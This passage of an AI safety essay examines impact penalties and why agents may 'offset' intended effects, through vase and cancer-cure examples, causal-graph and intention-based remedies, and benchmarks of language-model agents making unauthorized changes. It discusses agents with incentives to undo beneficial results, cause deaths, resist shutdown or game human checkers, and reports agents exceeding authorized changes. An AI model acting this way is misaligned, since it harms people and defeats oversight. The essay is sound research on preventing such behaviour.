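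This objection applies to impact penalties in general as well as to the remedy. When an agent can't undo its task, a one-time reward also has to exceed the whole future penalty before the agent will act, and a reward that large outweighs the penalty for the same harms. The state-based reward extends the problem to tasks that the agent could have undone.

Lindner and colleagues also point out that many tasks have no distinct finished state. In their example of a chemical plant, the system earns reward in proportion to the rate of production. Customers use up the product, so the designer cannot tell from any later state of the world that the work is done. Some continuing tasks do have a state the designer can check at any moment, such as a clean kitchen. For a courier robot, the designer could reward every step on which a delivered parcel is still at its address.

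But the courier then loses reward when a customer throws a parcel away, so it has a reason to stop the customer. Likewise, an agent that earns reward for each step with an intact vase gains by protecting the vase from an owner who later decides to get rid of it. This is a form of interference caused by the remedy itself. The formal test for interference sets the task reward to zero, so it can't detect the problem.

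The remaining objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to stay switched on. In the vase example with a one-time reward, an agent that has rescued the vase can only lose reward from then on, so it would benefit from a shutdown that ends the run. If it instead earns 2.5 per step, its net gain is 1.5 per step, and it would lose 15 if it were shut down with ten steps left.

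A measure that counts gains as well as losses might deter the agent from disabling its off switch, as it did in the gridworld tests by Krakovna and colleagues. But the agents in those tests earned a reward only for reaching a goal, so they had no reason to stay on afterward. Krakovna and colleagues add that the result does not hold in another test world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the run.

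A designer could weaken the agent's incentive to resist shutdown by letting the run continue afterward and still giving reward for as long as the vase is whole. Being switched off has the same effect as taking the no-op, so an agent whose result lasts by itself would lose no reward. An agent whose result needs upkeep, such as repeated vaccination, would still have a reason to resist. Of the three objections, this one seems the easiest to address.

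On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna acknowledged that her approach requires more work on the reward function. Some designers still rule out offsetting altogether. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, compares the three baselines and adopts the stepwise one.

### The cured disease

Suppose a designer rewards a disease-curing agent for every year in which nobody has the disease. If the reward is large enough, the agent will not bring the disease back. But in the earlier example, the cure also lowers deaths from 60 million a year to 50 million, which adds 10β to the penalty, and the agent can still cancel that fall by killing people in other ways. Raising the reward from 1 to 1,000 doesn't change this incentive, because the agent gets the reward whether or not it kills people.

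The designer can add a second reward, larger than 10β, for every year with no more than 50 million deaths. The agent then has to look for savings further along:

| Wanted effect | What the agent can do if the task reward omits it |
|---|---|
| The disease is absent | Bring it back |
| Fewer people die | Cause other deaths |
| The population is larger | Prevent births |
| Survivors work and earn | Keep them out of jobs |
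| Firms and schools expand to serve them | Obstruct the expansion |

The rewards also have to grow with the effects. If 10 million more people survive each year, ignoring later births and deaths, the population is 10 million above the baseline after one year and 100 million above it after ten. The penalty rises from 10β to 100β a year. A fixed reward of 20β for the larger population would protect it at first but fail in the third year.

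Effects also branch, so if each one leads to three more that the designer wants to keep, the list has 121 entries by the fourth step from the cure. Many branches would merge, but the designer also has to judge each effect separately to leave out unwanted ones, such as a housing shortage. Each entry also gives the agent a new responsibility. An agent rewarded for keeping deaths at or below 50 million loses that reward if a war elsewhere raises them to 55 million, so it has a reason to intervene in the war.

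Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a similar objection with Krakovna. People would want a cure for cancer, or an invention like the internet, because of everything they could do with it afterward, and he doubted that a designer could write all of that into a reward. He also worried that an agent might produce something unusable that technically met the request. Krakovna said she was not sure the approach was feasible. Specifying every good effect downstream of a goal was "pretty difficult", she said, and such effects could be hard to separate from side effects. For example, the builder of a nuclear power plant should clean up its pollution, but the inventor of a cure should not shorten the lives it has extended. Lindner and colleagues go further and say that rewarding every consequence is impossible except in simple tasks.

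Krakovna's division of labor therefore works when the task and its purpose are nearly the same, as with the vase. For a cure, a list of the wanted effects would be close to a full account of what people value, and the penalty was meant to make such an account unnecessary. Naiff and Goel observe that a complete reward function could discourage side effects by itself.

### Restarting the baseline at each reward

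When no such reward is feasible, Vika's second proposal is to keep the one-time reward and restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives it. From then on, side effects are measured against a world in which the agent finished the task and did nothing more.

In the vase example, the agent receives 50 at step 3, and the new baseline begins with the vase already off the belt. Keeping the vase there adds no further penalty, so the total is 50. If the agent puts it back, the vase breaks at step 9, and twelve steps of deviation reduce the total to 38. The proposal also handles the open door, because the agent earns its reward only at the store and until then has a reason to close the door behind it.

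The baseline starts from the last rewarded state and then moves forward as the world would if the agent did nothing. Flo's summary of the post at first described the baseline as the last rewarded state itself, which Vika corrected. If the baseline stayed fixed at that state, it would be a new starting-state baseline, and the agent would begin to prevent changes that other people make.

The restart adds everything the agent has changed so far to the baseline, wanted or not. Once the agent has earned its reward for clearing the infection, the patient's damaged kidneys are part of the baseline, so treating them would count as a deviation. If the reward had arrived a month later, treating the kidneys during that month would have reduced the agent's penalty. The timing of the reward therefore determines which effects the agent has a reason to repair.

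This is why Vika assumes that task rewards are sparse (they arrive rarely) and that the designer hasn't added shaping terms, which are small extra rewards that guide learning. If the shopping agent earned a little for each step toward the store, the baseline would restart just after the agent went through the door, and the agent would have no reason to close it. If a reward arrived at every step, the baseline would restart every time and become the stepwise baseline. A designer therefore can't combine the restart with a state-based reward, which arrives at every step once the task is done.

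Restarting the baseline also requires rollouts. Suppose the agent releases a cure whose manufacture will poison a river two years later. The agent receives its reward on release, and the new baseline already includes the factory, so the river is poisoned in both the actual world and the baseline, and the deviation is zero. Even visible damage would bring little penalty if the agent caused it one step before the reward. At each restart, the designer therefore has to use rollouts to predict what follows from the actual state and from the old baseline, and subtract a penalty for the difference. The designer has to make the same comparison when the run ends, because some harm appears only later.

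Comparing rollouts doesn't distinguish the poisoned river from the lives saved, so the agent is penalized for both. If the lives count as a deviation of 10 and the river as 1, the penalty for releasing the cure is 11β. This gives the agent a reason to reduce the predicted benefits beforehand. For example, if it is rewarded for handing over any cure, it can hand over one that works for only half the patients, which reduces the penalty for saving lives from 10β to 5β.

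After the baseline restarts, the agent gains nothing by canceling the cure's benefits, because fewer deaths, a larger population and everything people do as a result also occur in the new baseline. Nobody has to list these benefits, which is a large advantage over the state-based reward. But the agent also gains nothing by undoing harm that appears after the restart. It has no reason to clean the river, and if the rollout failed to predict the poisoning, the agent never loses any reward for it.

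If the task has a clear moment of completion, restarting at the reward also avoids the offsetting that can still happen within the fixed windows Naiff and Goel describe. Krakovna set the same condition when she raised the idea on AXRP. She called the idea "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer to the problem of downstream effects.

### The Markov property

Inaction baselines, with or without restarts, also complicate training. Standard reinforcement learning relies on rewards having the Markov property, which means they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, regardless of how the agent got there. A tabular learner keeps a single estimate for each action in each state, which makes sense only if the action has the same prospects every time the agent is in that state.

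The stepwise baseline has the property because the designer can compute that baseline from the previous state alone. The inaction baseline lacks the property because it also depends on the time step. Suppose the agent is standing next to the rescued vase. At step 4, the vase is also whole in the baseline, so there is no penalty. At step 10, the baseline vase has broken, and the agent loses β. The room looks the same at both steps, so a learner with a single table entry for it would average the two cases.

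Adding a clock to the state solves this but makes the table larger. With 100 states and 20 steps, the learner needs entries for 2,000 combinations instead of 100. If the baseline can restart, the learner also has to track the state where the baseline last restarted, which could raise the number to 200,000. This is still manageable in a toy world, but the table grows quickly in larger ones.

Drawing one comparison state at random from the inaction rollout, as Vika suggests, can create an interference incentive, which the inaction baseline was supposed to avoid. In the vase example, 15 of the 20 possible states contain a broken vase and 5 a whole one. With this simple measure, the expected penalty is 0.75β for each step on which the actual vase is whole and 0.25β for each step on which it is broken. An agent that does nothing loses 7.5β on average, while one that breaks the vase at the first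 step loses 5β.

Flo asked how Krakovna's other suggestion, a single penalty computed at the start, would make learning easier, since it would depend on the agent's complete policy. Krakovna replied that the designer could choose a random number N, simulate the agent's policy and the baseline policy for N steps each, and compare the resulting states. If N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20, the expected penalty is 0.75β for keeping the vase, 0.15β for putting it back and 0 for doing nothing. This penalty gives the agent no reason to interfere, but it still gives the agent a reason to undo the rescue, so a state-based reward or something else must protect the result. The method also requires a complete model of the environment.

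Griffin, Skalse and colleagues avoid that requirement. According to *All's Well That Ends Well*, their penalties work immediately with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without predicting outcomes. Because the total penalty depends only on the final impact, keeping the vase reduces the reward by β once, and a state-based reward above β/12 per step would be enough to protect it. But with an inaction baseline, the comparison state would still change over time, so the learner would still need a clock.

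## Can causal structure or human judgement say which effects are intended?

A designer who can't list every wanted effect of a cure might still be able to give the agent a rule for recognizing them. To compare the candidates, suppose a health ministry asks an agent for a cancer cure, and the agent builds a factory to make it. Each arrow below runs from a cause to its direct effect:

- factory → cure → fewer deaths → older population → strained pensions
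- cure → less pain
- cure → empty clinics → displaced clinic staff
- factory → polluted river

The ministry wants the agent to clean the river and not reverse the fall in deaths. It regrets the strain on pensions and the lost jobs. It would welcome some remedies for these, but not one that brings cancer back.

### Protecting what the goal causes

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph like this one to identify the intended effects. When the task is to reach a goal state, the graph shows which later states the goal state causes. A suitable baseline would stop the agent from interfering with those states but still let it offset its other effects. They offer this as a direction for research and don't specify how to build the baseline.

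One proposal is to protect the goal's "children", which in a causal graph are only its direct effects. Taken literally, this would protect a cure's direct effects (fewer deaths, less pain and empty clinics) but not the older population that results. The agent could still lower its penalty by offsetting that change, perhaps by forcing pensioners to move abroad. A designer can prevent this by protecting all of the cure's effects, direct and indirect.

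A designer can do this by using two baselines at once. The designer compares everything downstream of the cure with a world that has the cure but where the agent does nothing more, and compares the river with a world where the agent never acted. Suppose the deviation measure adds 1 for each of the seven effects beyond the factory and the cure. With an ordinary inaction baseline, the deviation is 7, and the agent can lower it by undoing any of the seven. With the two baselines, the deviation is 1, for the pollution, and the agent can lower it only by cleaning the river. If the designer instead restarted the baseline when the cure was ready, the new baseline would include the pollution as well as the saved lives.

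The graph also gives a sensible result for the drug that clears an infection but damages the kidneys. The injection causes both changes, but the cleared infection doesn't cause the kidney damage, so the agent may repair the kidneys.

The rule fails when success does harm. Strained pensions and displaced staff are downstream of the cure, so the agent has no reason to help with either. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent loses β for trying to help. The rule also doesn't cover benefits that arise on the way to the goal. A refrigerator that the agent repaired to store a drug isn't downstream of the cured patient, so the agent still gains by breaking it again.

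Whether an effect counts as a consequence of the goal depends largely on where the designer places the goal in the causal chain. If the ministry defines the task as getting the factory into production, the river's pollution is a consequence of the goal, and the agent has no reason to clean it up. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that have no goal state, such as running the chemical plant in their example.

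The designer only has to draw the graph and mark the goal, without ranking any effects. But the rule assumes that every effect of success is worth keeping. It also treats each variable as a whole, which is a problem when a variable has several causes. If the polluted river poisons people, the number of deaths depends on both the river and the cure, and the agent should counteract only the river's contribution.

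### Ignoring effects along chosen paths

A designer can separate those contributions by choosing paths through the graph instead of variables. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train agents this way in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They start from the result that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the causal graph has a path from the agent's decision through that variable to its reward. Their method cuts the path by calculating the reward as if the variable had the value it would have had under a default action.

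In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the method removes only its incentive to cause the fall.

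Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their objective from an impact penalty. An agent with their objective has no incentive to move the person off the path, but it isn't trying to keep them there either. A designer could, however, apply the same calculation to a penalty. In the earlier mortality example, the penalty was β · |c + o − 60|, where c is cancer deaths and o is all other deaths, in millions. A cure incurred a penalty of 10β, which the agent could remove by killing ten million people.

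Now suppose the designer cuts the path from the cure to the death rate. When calculating the penalty, the designer holds c at 10, its value without a cure, and lets everything else vary:

β · |10 + o − 60|

If the agent only cures cancer, o is 50 and the penalty is zero. If it also kills ten million people, o is 60 and the penalty is 10β. The agent now loses reward for the killing but not for the cure. Cutting every arrow that leaves the cure would also exempt the older population and whatever follows from it, without anyone having to list those effects.

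The penalty also no longer counts the strain on pensions, so an agent choosing between two cures has no reason to prefer the one that causes less of it. If the designer had drawn addiction as an effect of the cure, the agent would not avoid a cure that left patients addicted to a painkiller.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for what they call delicate parts of the world, which an agent could easily harm by deliberate action and for which it is hard to specify a reward. A person's political beliefs are an example, since designers may disagree about which beliefs are better, or think it wrong for a machine to promote any of them. Removing the agent's incentive to influence such a variable is enough to protect it only if the variable is also stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm it. They compare a variable that is both delicate and stable to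 a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

They showed why stability matters with a simulated recommendation system that served 10 types of user. Cutting the causal path through users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the system recommended articles at random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

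Pensions are not stable in this sense, because a cure strains them even if no one intends it to. The death rate is not stable either. If the designer cut every causal path to it, instead of only the one through the cure, the agent would not be penalized for deaths caused by careless manufacturing.

The method also requires predicting what would happen in a world where the factory exists and the agent earns its reward for the cure, but people die as if there were no cure. Experiments alone can't measure path-specific effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest approximations, such as predicting how the variable would change under a trusted default policy, or freezing it at its present value.

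The designer chooses the paths. Farquhar and colleagues say that what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. The method needs less knowledge of values than a complete reward function does, because nobody has to say which political beliefs or death rates are best, but someone still has to judge which effects the agent can safely ignore.

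### Exempting a message

Armstrong and Levinstein took the more direct approach of looking for ways to exempt the intended impact from the penalty. They observed that designers usually have a much clearer idea of the good impact they want than of the harmful ones.

Their simplest method exempts the contents of a message. Write X for the event that the system is turned on, ¬X for the event that the signal to turn it on fails, and O for the message it sends. V_w is one possible combination of values for the many features that the designer tracks. The penalty becomes

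R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

Both probabilities are conditional on the message being O. When the system is off, this condition only makes sense if a random generator can produce the same message.

Suppose the message is the recipe for a cancer cure. The comparison world is one in which the generator happened to produce that recipe. People there also recover, live longer and strain the pension system, so the AI gains nothing by counteracting these effects. The penalty still discourages it from affecting the world in other ways, such as by escaping from its computer. But the penalty doesn't count any of the recipe's effects, including harmful ones, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message could still be very dangerous.

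A variant instead exempts a later announcement from the penalty. For example, people ask the system for stock market advice and plan to announce after a year whether the advice was good. The penalty compares a world where the system gave good advice with one where a random choice turned out equally well. If the system picks one of a thousand stocks and people announce that it did best, a random choice would lead to the same announcement one time in a thousand.

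To find a cure, the system could choose one of a thousand candidate drugs for a trial. A drug that cured cancer but also had some bizarre effect would stand out from an ordinary lucky choice, so the penalty would discourage it. This is safer than exempting the whole message. However, Armstrong and Levinstein want the announcement to have a reasonable chance of happening without the system, which rules out cures that nobody would find by luck.

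They also describe a way for two systems to deflect an asteroid that neither would deflect alone. One calculates the laser's horizontal aim and the other its vertical aim, and each evaluates its actions only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate changes almost nothing. Two systems could likewise each produce one of two drugs that cure a disease only when taken together. Neither system would count the saved lives as its own impact, so neither would reduce its penalty by offsetting them.

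This works only while the systems can't see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein add that if the systems were robots moving around in the world, each would notice that the other was active, and their behavior would become unpredictable. These exemptions all suit a question-answering system better than an agent that keeps acting after the cure exists. They require very little knowledge of values, because the designer specifies only the message, the announcement or the division of labor. But people have to check the exempted result themselves.

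### Can a definition of intention help?

An intended effect is a change that the person who set the task wants it to produce. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define intention formally, and a designer might hope to use such a definition to sort the effects of a cure into intended and unintended ones.

In work with Max Kleiman-Weiner, Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, starts from the idea that someone intends to affect an outcome if they wouldn't have acted had the action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this into a test. Let a be the action that someone chose, a′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes of a. The person intended the outcomes in Y if

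U(a) ≤ U(a′, with Y guaranteed)

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. Here U is the person's expected utility. In other words, if the alternative were certain to produce the same outcomes, the person would be at least as happy with it.

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Under this test, an agent can also intend the means to its goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to acquire the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them.

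Halpern's definition first identifies the variables someone wants to affect, such as whether a patient survives an operation, and then picks out their intended values. Ward and colleagues find a fault in the second step, using the example of a system that earns reward when a user watches videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the system, but the system can't influence whether it happens. Under Halpern's definition, as they restate it, the system intends the user to watch only in that case, whereas under their own definition it intends this only when its choice of video determines whether the user watches.

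The test can be applied to the ministry with some invented values. Suppose running the program costs the ministry 4, and it values the effects as follows:

| Effect | Value to the ministry | Intended under the test? | What the ministry wants the agent to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 10 | Yes | Keep it |
| Less pain | 4 | No | Keep it |
| Older population | 0 | No | Leave it alone |
| Displaced clinic staff | −1 | No | Help them find other work |
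| Strained pensions | −2 | No | Relieve it |
| Polluted river | −1 | No | Clean it |

The cure is worth 10 + 4 − 1 − 2 − 1 − 4 = 6 to the ministry, and having no cure is worth 0. If deaths were going to fall anyway, pensions would come under the same strain, and having no cure would be worth 10 − 2 = 8. The ministry would then prefer no cure, so it intended the fall in deaths. If only the pain were going to disappear anyway, having no cure would be worth 4, and the ministry would still ask for the cure. Adding other outcomes to the end of the pain doesn't make it count as intended, because any set that raises the value of having no cure to 6 contains either the fall in deaths or the cure itself, and each of those is enough alone.

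So the test doesn't count the relief of pain as intended, although the ministry values it at 4. An agent that protected only intended effects could gain by making the survivors suffer. And if the agent canceled every unintended effect, it would also try to keep the population young and the clinics staffed. A useful rule has to separate effects the ministry wants, effects it accepts and effects it wants the agent to prevent or reverse, which the distinction between intended and unintended effects doesn't do.

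Lawyers have a broader notion, indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. An agent that protected all of these effects would err in the other direction, by protecting too much. If the ministry were almost certain that the factory would pollute the river, the agent would leave the pollution there.

Even the judgement that the ministry intended to prevent deaths depends on what else it could have done. Halpern illustrates this with a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and that everyone expected him to take, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, if the ministry's alternative was a treatment that saves as many lives but leaves patients in pain, it intended only to relieve pain. Choosing the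 alternatives therefore raises much the same difficulty as choosing a baseline.

The test is more useful for detecting offsetting. Ward and colleagues have a version that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. They apply it to an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for running there.

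An experimenter could do the same with the vase. If the agent stops returning to the conveyor belt once someone else has broken the vase, this suggests that it was returning so that the vase would break. But the agent that closes the door behind it would also change its behavior if someone guaranteed that the vase indoors was safe. The test detects deliberate offsetting in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which is welcome.

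The test can also give the wrong answer for systems that don't behave like consistent maximizers. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

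A designer can apply the test to an agent without knowing anything about human values, but would need the whole table of values above to apply it to the ministry. A designer who had that table could put it in the reward and wouldn't need the test.

### Asking the person who set the task

The agent could instead ask about the effects it is unsure of. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an AI system asks a human overseer which features of the environment it may change, choosing the most informative questions. Lindner and colleagues also suggest using the impact penalty to decide when to ask. A large deviation would then prompt a request for feedback instead of automatically reducing the reward, which could help when the penalty conflicts with a valuable task.

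This works well for the cure at first. The predicted fall in deaths is an enormous deviation, so the agent asks about it, and the ministry says that it is welcome. But what a yes permits depends on how the agent words the question. If the agent asks whether it may change the death rate, a yes also permits it to raise the rate. If it asks whether it may lower the rate to 50 million a year, a yes doesn't tell it whether it may later move the rate back to 60 million. The ministry has to rule on directions and causes as well as features, and there are more directions and causes than features to ask about.

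Another possibility is to ask only once, using the ministry's expectations as the baseline. The agent then loses reward for departing from those expectations. The ministry expected a cure and fewer deaths, so the agent is not penalized for either, but it would be penalized for a wave of killings. The agent therefore does not need to be told separately which effects are wanted.

However, people's expectations are often wrong. If the ministry expected the cure to save 8 million lives a year and it saves 10 million, the agent can remove the deviation by letting 2 million people die. The baseline also includes any harm the ministry expected, so if it expected the factory to pollute the river, the agent has no reason to clean up the pollution. The ministry may also have had no definite expectation about pensions thirty years from now, or its officials may have disagreed, in which case the designer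 has to invent one.

### Predicting what people would object to

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent that avoids changing a variable if it predicts that a person would call the change problematic. In an exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's low-impact page, he argued that an agent could make these predictions once it had learned from enough human answers. Nobody would have to write a list of forbidden effects or a formula for impact.

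Christiano accepted that the agent might fail to learn which changes are important, because importance depends on complicated human values, but he thought it might still learn which changes are big. If 1 percent of big changes are important, a reasonable learner should predict importance at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1 percent chance of being important. An agent that used those predictions cautiously should therefore do no worse than one with a separate measure of impact. He also thought learning had a better record than designing such concepts by hand, and he doubted that low impact would ever have a clean theoretical definition.

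Yudkowsky doubted that the predictions would stay accurate in unfamiliar cases, especially when a planner searched for actions that passed the test. An image classifier can fail on a carefully chosen pattern of static, and a learned notion of acceptable change might fail similarly whenever the agent gained new options. He wanted designers to understand the concept the agent had learned. If low impact had an understandable core, they could check that the agent had learned that core and not an odd substitute.

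He also worried about the number of false alarms. Suppose ten people can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones per day, or 440 checks in all. If the agent ranks a catastrophic action as only the thousandth most suspicious item, the checkers won't get to it, and the action will go ahead if the agent is allowed to act at all. Christiano himself recognized a related danger. He was most concerned about the change from a weak agent with simple plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, some of which might be optimized to look low-impact.

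Offsetting is a hard case for Christiano's argument about big changes because it makes the net change small. An agent that rescues the vase and then puts it back leaves the room the same as in the inaction baseline, so a person has no change to call problematic. The agent would have to predict objections to the act of putting the vase back. Most people would object to that immediately, so a predictor trained on questions about actions could do well here. If the task involved a cure, the predictor would also have to recognize less obvious forms of offsetting, such as a distribution plan that happens to reach fewer patients.

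If it worked, this would be the only rule here that could treat every effect in the diagram correctly, because it could learn that the ministry wants the lives saved, accepts the empty clinics and wants the river cleaned. It would also need the most knowledge of human values. In Christiano's proposal, the agent learns that knowledge from people's answers, so the designer doesn't have to write it down, but it is harder to check.

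### How much must an impact measure know about values?

Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge an impact measure needs. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Koen Holtman asked her and Turner how far a measure could go without "semantic structure", his term for information about what different changes mean to people. He imagined an agent that has to choose between driving over one human, several pigeons or several cats. People have particular ideas about how those lives compare, and Holtman doubted that a designer could reproduce those ideas by adjusting a few constants in a formula about lost options.

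Turner answered that impact measures have two purposes. One is to stop very capable systems from seizing power, and he thought any clean solution to this would need no semantic structure. The other is to prevent ordinary side effects, and he agreed that fully solving this would need semantic structure. Whether a pigeon matters more than a cat depends on human values. Other effects, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, are too far away to affect the agent's options.

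Holtman agreed that preventing power-seeking should need less semantic structure, but he thought it would still need some. In his view, power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when agents with different goals compete, so researchers would need at least a model with more than one player. Turner replied that the simplest workable design would just keep the AI from gaining much power.

Deciding which results of a cure to keep depends on what people value, so it belongs with Turner's second purpose. A limit on power might still prevent the worst forms of offsetting. An agent that can't gain much power would struggle to kill ten million people or suppress a cure once every hospital has it. But it could withhold a recipe or weaken a drug before release, since neither takes much power.

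Krakovna wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible. She thought that agents might learn what they need without explicit instruction, by observing how people have arranged the world, and that the designer could then build this into the measure's weights. Holtman pointed out that such methods still import semantic structure. Even when the penalty is just based on a button that the owner presses to show disapproval, each press draws on everything the owner knows and cares about. A rule against departing too far from the existing world likewise relies on all the choices people made in arranging it.

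For many side effects, the way people have arranged the world is good evidence of what they want. An agent can infer that people want their vases whole because they keep them on shelves. This evidence is less helpful for the results of curing cancer, because people have arranged their hospitals, pensions and working lives for a world in which cancer is common. An agent that relied on it might wrongly conclude that people want cancer wards to stay full.

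## Has offsetting been tested beyond small gridworlds?

The gridworlds in which agents put a rescued vase back on its belt have only a few dozen states. Researchers have since tried impact penalties in a much larger simulated world, and others have counted the unrequested changes that language-model agents make to files, calendars and support tickets. None of these studies looked for offsetting, so they don't show whether it happens outside small gridworlds.

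### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, had built the game to test whether agents avoid side effects they have not been told about. The game takes place on a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so each cell lives or dies at every step according to how many of its eight neighbors are alive. The agent can create or destroy living cells beside it. Its task is to build gray patterns on blue squares or remove red cells, then leave through an exit. There are fragile green patterns nearby, and disturbing them does not change the agent's reward.

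The penalty used the stepwise baseline, as in the 2019 gridworld tests, but without inaction rollouts and with one auxiliary goal instead of 30. The researchers took that goal from a neural network trained to compress the agent's view of the grid into a single number, rather than choosing it by hand.

They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each run with those that would have been present if the agent had done nothing. The table compares agents trained by the same algorithm with and without the penalty.

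| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are sizable reductions, but the researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and the results depended on which levels they used. When the researchers raised β far enough, the agent stopped moving.

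### Could a SafeLife agent gain by undoing its task?

An agent gains from undoing its work only if it keeps its reward afterward and escapes a penalty that would otherwise continue. Neither condition held in the SafeLife test. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue square and 1 for each red cell it removes, but loses those points if the new cell dies or the red cell comes back. The stepwise baseline also adds no penalty for leaving a finished pattern alone.

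The agents probably had enough time to offset. On the task with more green cells, runs averaged about 780 steps with the penalty and 472 without it, and destroying a neighboring cell takes one step. But those figures cover whole runs, so they don't measure how long an agent stayed after finishing the task. An agent under a continuing penalty could also escape it by walking to the exit, which ends the level and earns another point.

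The published scores would not have shown a reversal either. The side-effect score covers only green cells, and the total reward is the same whether the agent never builds a gray cell or builds one and then destroys it. The lower reward on one task could therefore mean that the agent built fewer cells out of caution or that it destroyed some it had built. Caution is more likely, because destroying a cell loses points.

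Wainwright and Eckersley warned that an inaction baseline might lead agents to offset their positive actions, and they used a starting-state baseline in their own experiments. The agent lost β for every cell it changed from its starting value and regained β if it restored the cell, but the penalty ignored cells that were part of the task. Even without that exemption, the agent would have had no reason to offset. Building a gray cell would give it 3 − β and destroying the cell would give it β − 3, so it would keep the cell if β was below 3 and never build it if β was above 3.

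This baseline did cause interference, as it had in the sushi restaurant. Some levels contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random. Agents with the penalty disturbed the yellow patterns more than agents without it, because destroying new cells brought the grid closer to its starting state. Some agents destroyed spawners rather than let them produce anything.

A few changes would turn SafeLife into a test of offsetting. Suppose the agent keeps its 3 points for building a gray cell whatever happens later, loses 0.1 at every step while the cell differs from an inaction baseline, and can't exit for 100 steps. It would end with 3 − 10 = −7 if it keeps the cell and 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 if it destroys the cell one step later. The experimenters would also have to record which cells the agent built and then destroyed, because the final grid wouldn't show them.

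### The trapped person and the vat

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* returns to small grids. Its scenario comes from a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats next to it, and in four of the six layouts a person is trapped in one of the vats. The agent gets no task reward for a rescue.

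The researchers chose the stepwise baseline so that the agent would not lose reward for changes it didn't cause, or lose it repeatedly for a single action. Their penalty counts only losses, averaged over randomly generated goals.

With this penalty alone, the agent almost never smashed a vat to save someone, rescuing the person in at most 0.3% of runs in any of the four layouts. The rescue rate rose to at least 99.5% when the researchers added a reward for actions that improve the other person's prospects. The agent estimates those prospects as if it were in that person's place. In a layout where nobody was trapped and a vat stood in the way, the agent with both the penalty and the added reward left 99.2% of the vats whole, compared with 3.8% for an agent with neither. These results fit Krakovna's view that the reward, not the penalty, should protect the effects a designer wants.

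However, no agent could have undone a rescue in these worlds, because it could only move, smash or wait, and none of those actions repairs a vat or puts a person back in one. An inaction baseline might have made the agent less willing to smash the vat, but it couldn't have caused offsetting.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

Language-model agents usually receive both their tasks and their limits in words. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the required result and the changes the agent was allowed to make, then replayed every change the agent made. Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, the agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four of the models also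 commented on a linked internal ticket.

Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. Many of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, for which the researchers counted any change as a violation unless the agent had first asked what the user meant. Without those requests, the figure falls to 4.1%.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) evaluates coding agents on 150 tasks, each with one hidden test for success and another for a particular kind of harm. For example, a user asks for a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text again on later runs. An agent can prevent the repetition by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. On average, the four agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. Such harm is probably much rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers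 kept only tasks on which weaker agents had caused it.

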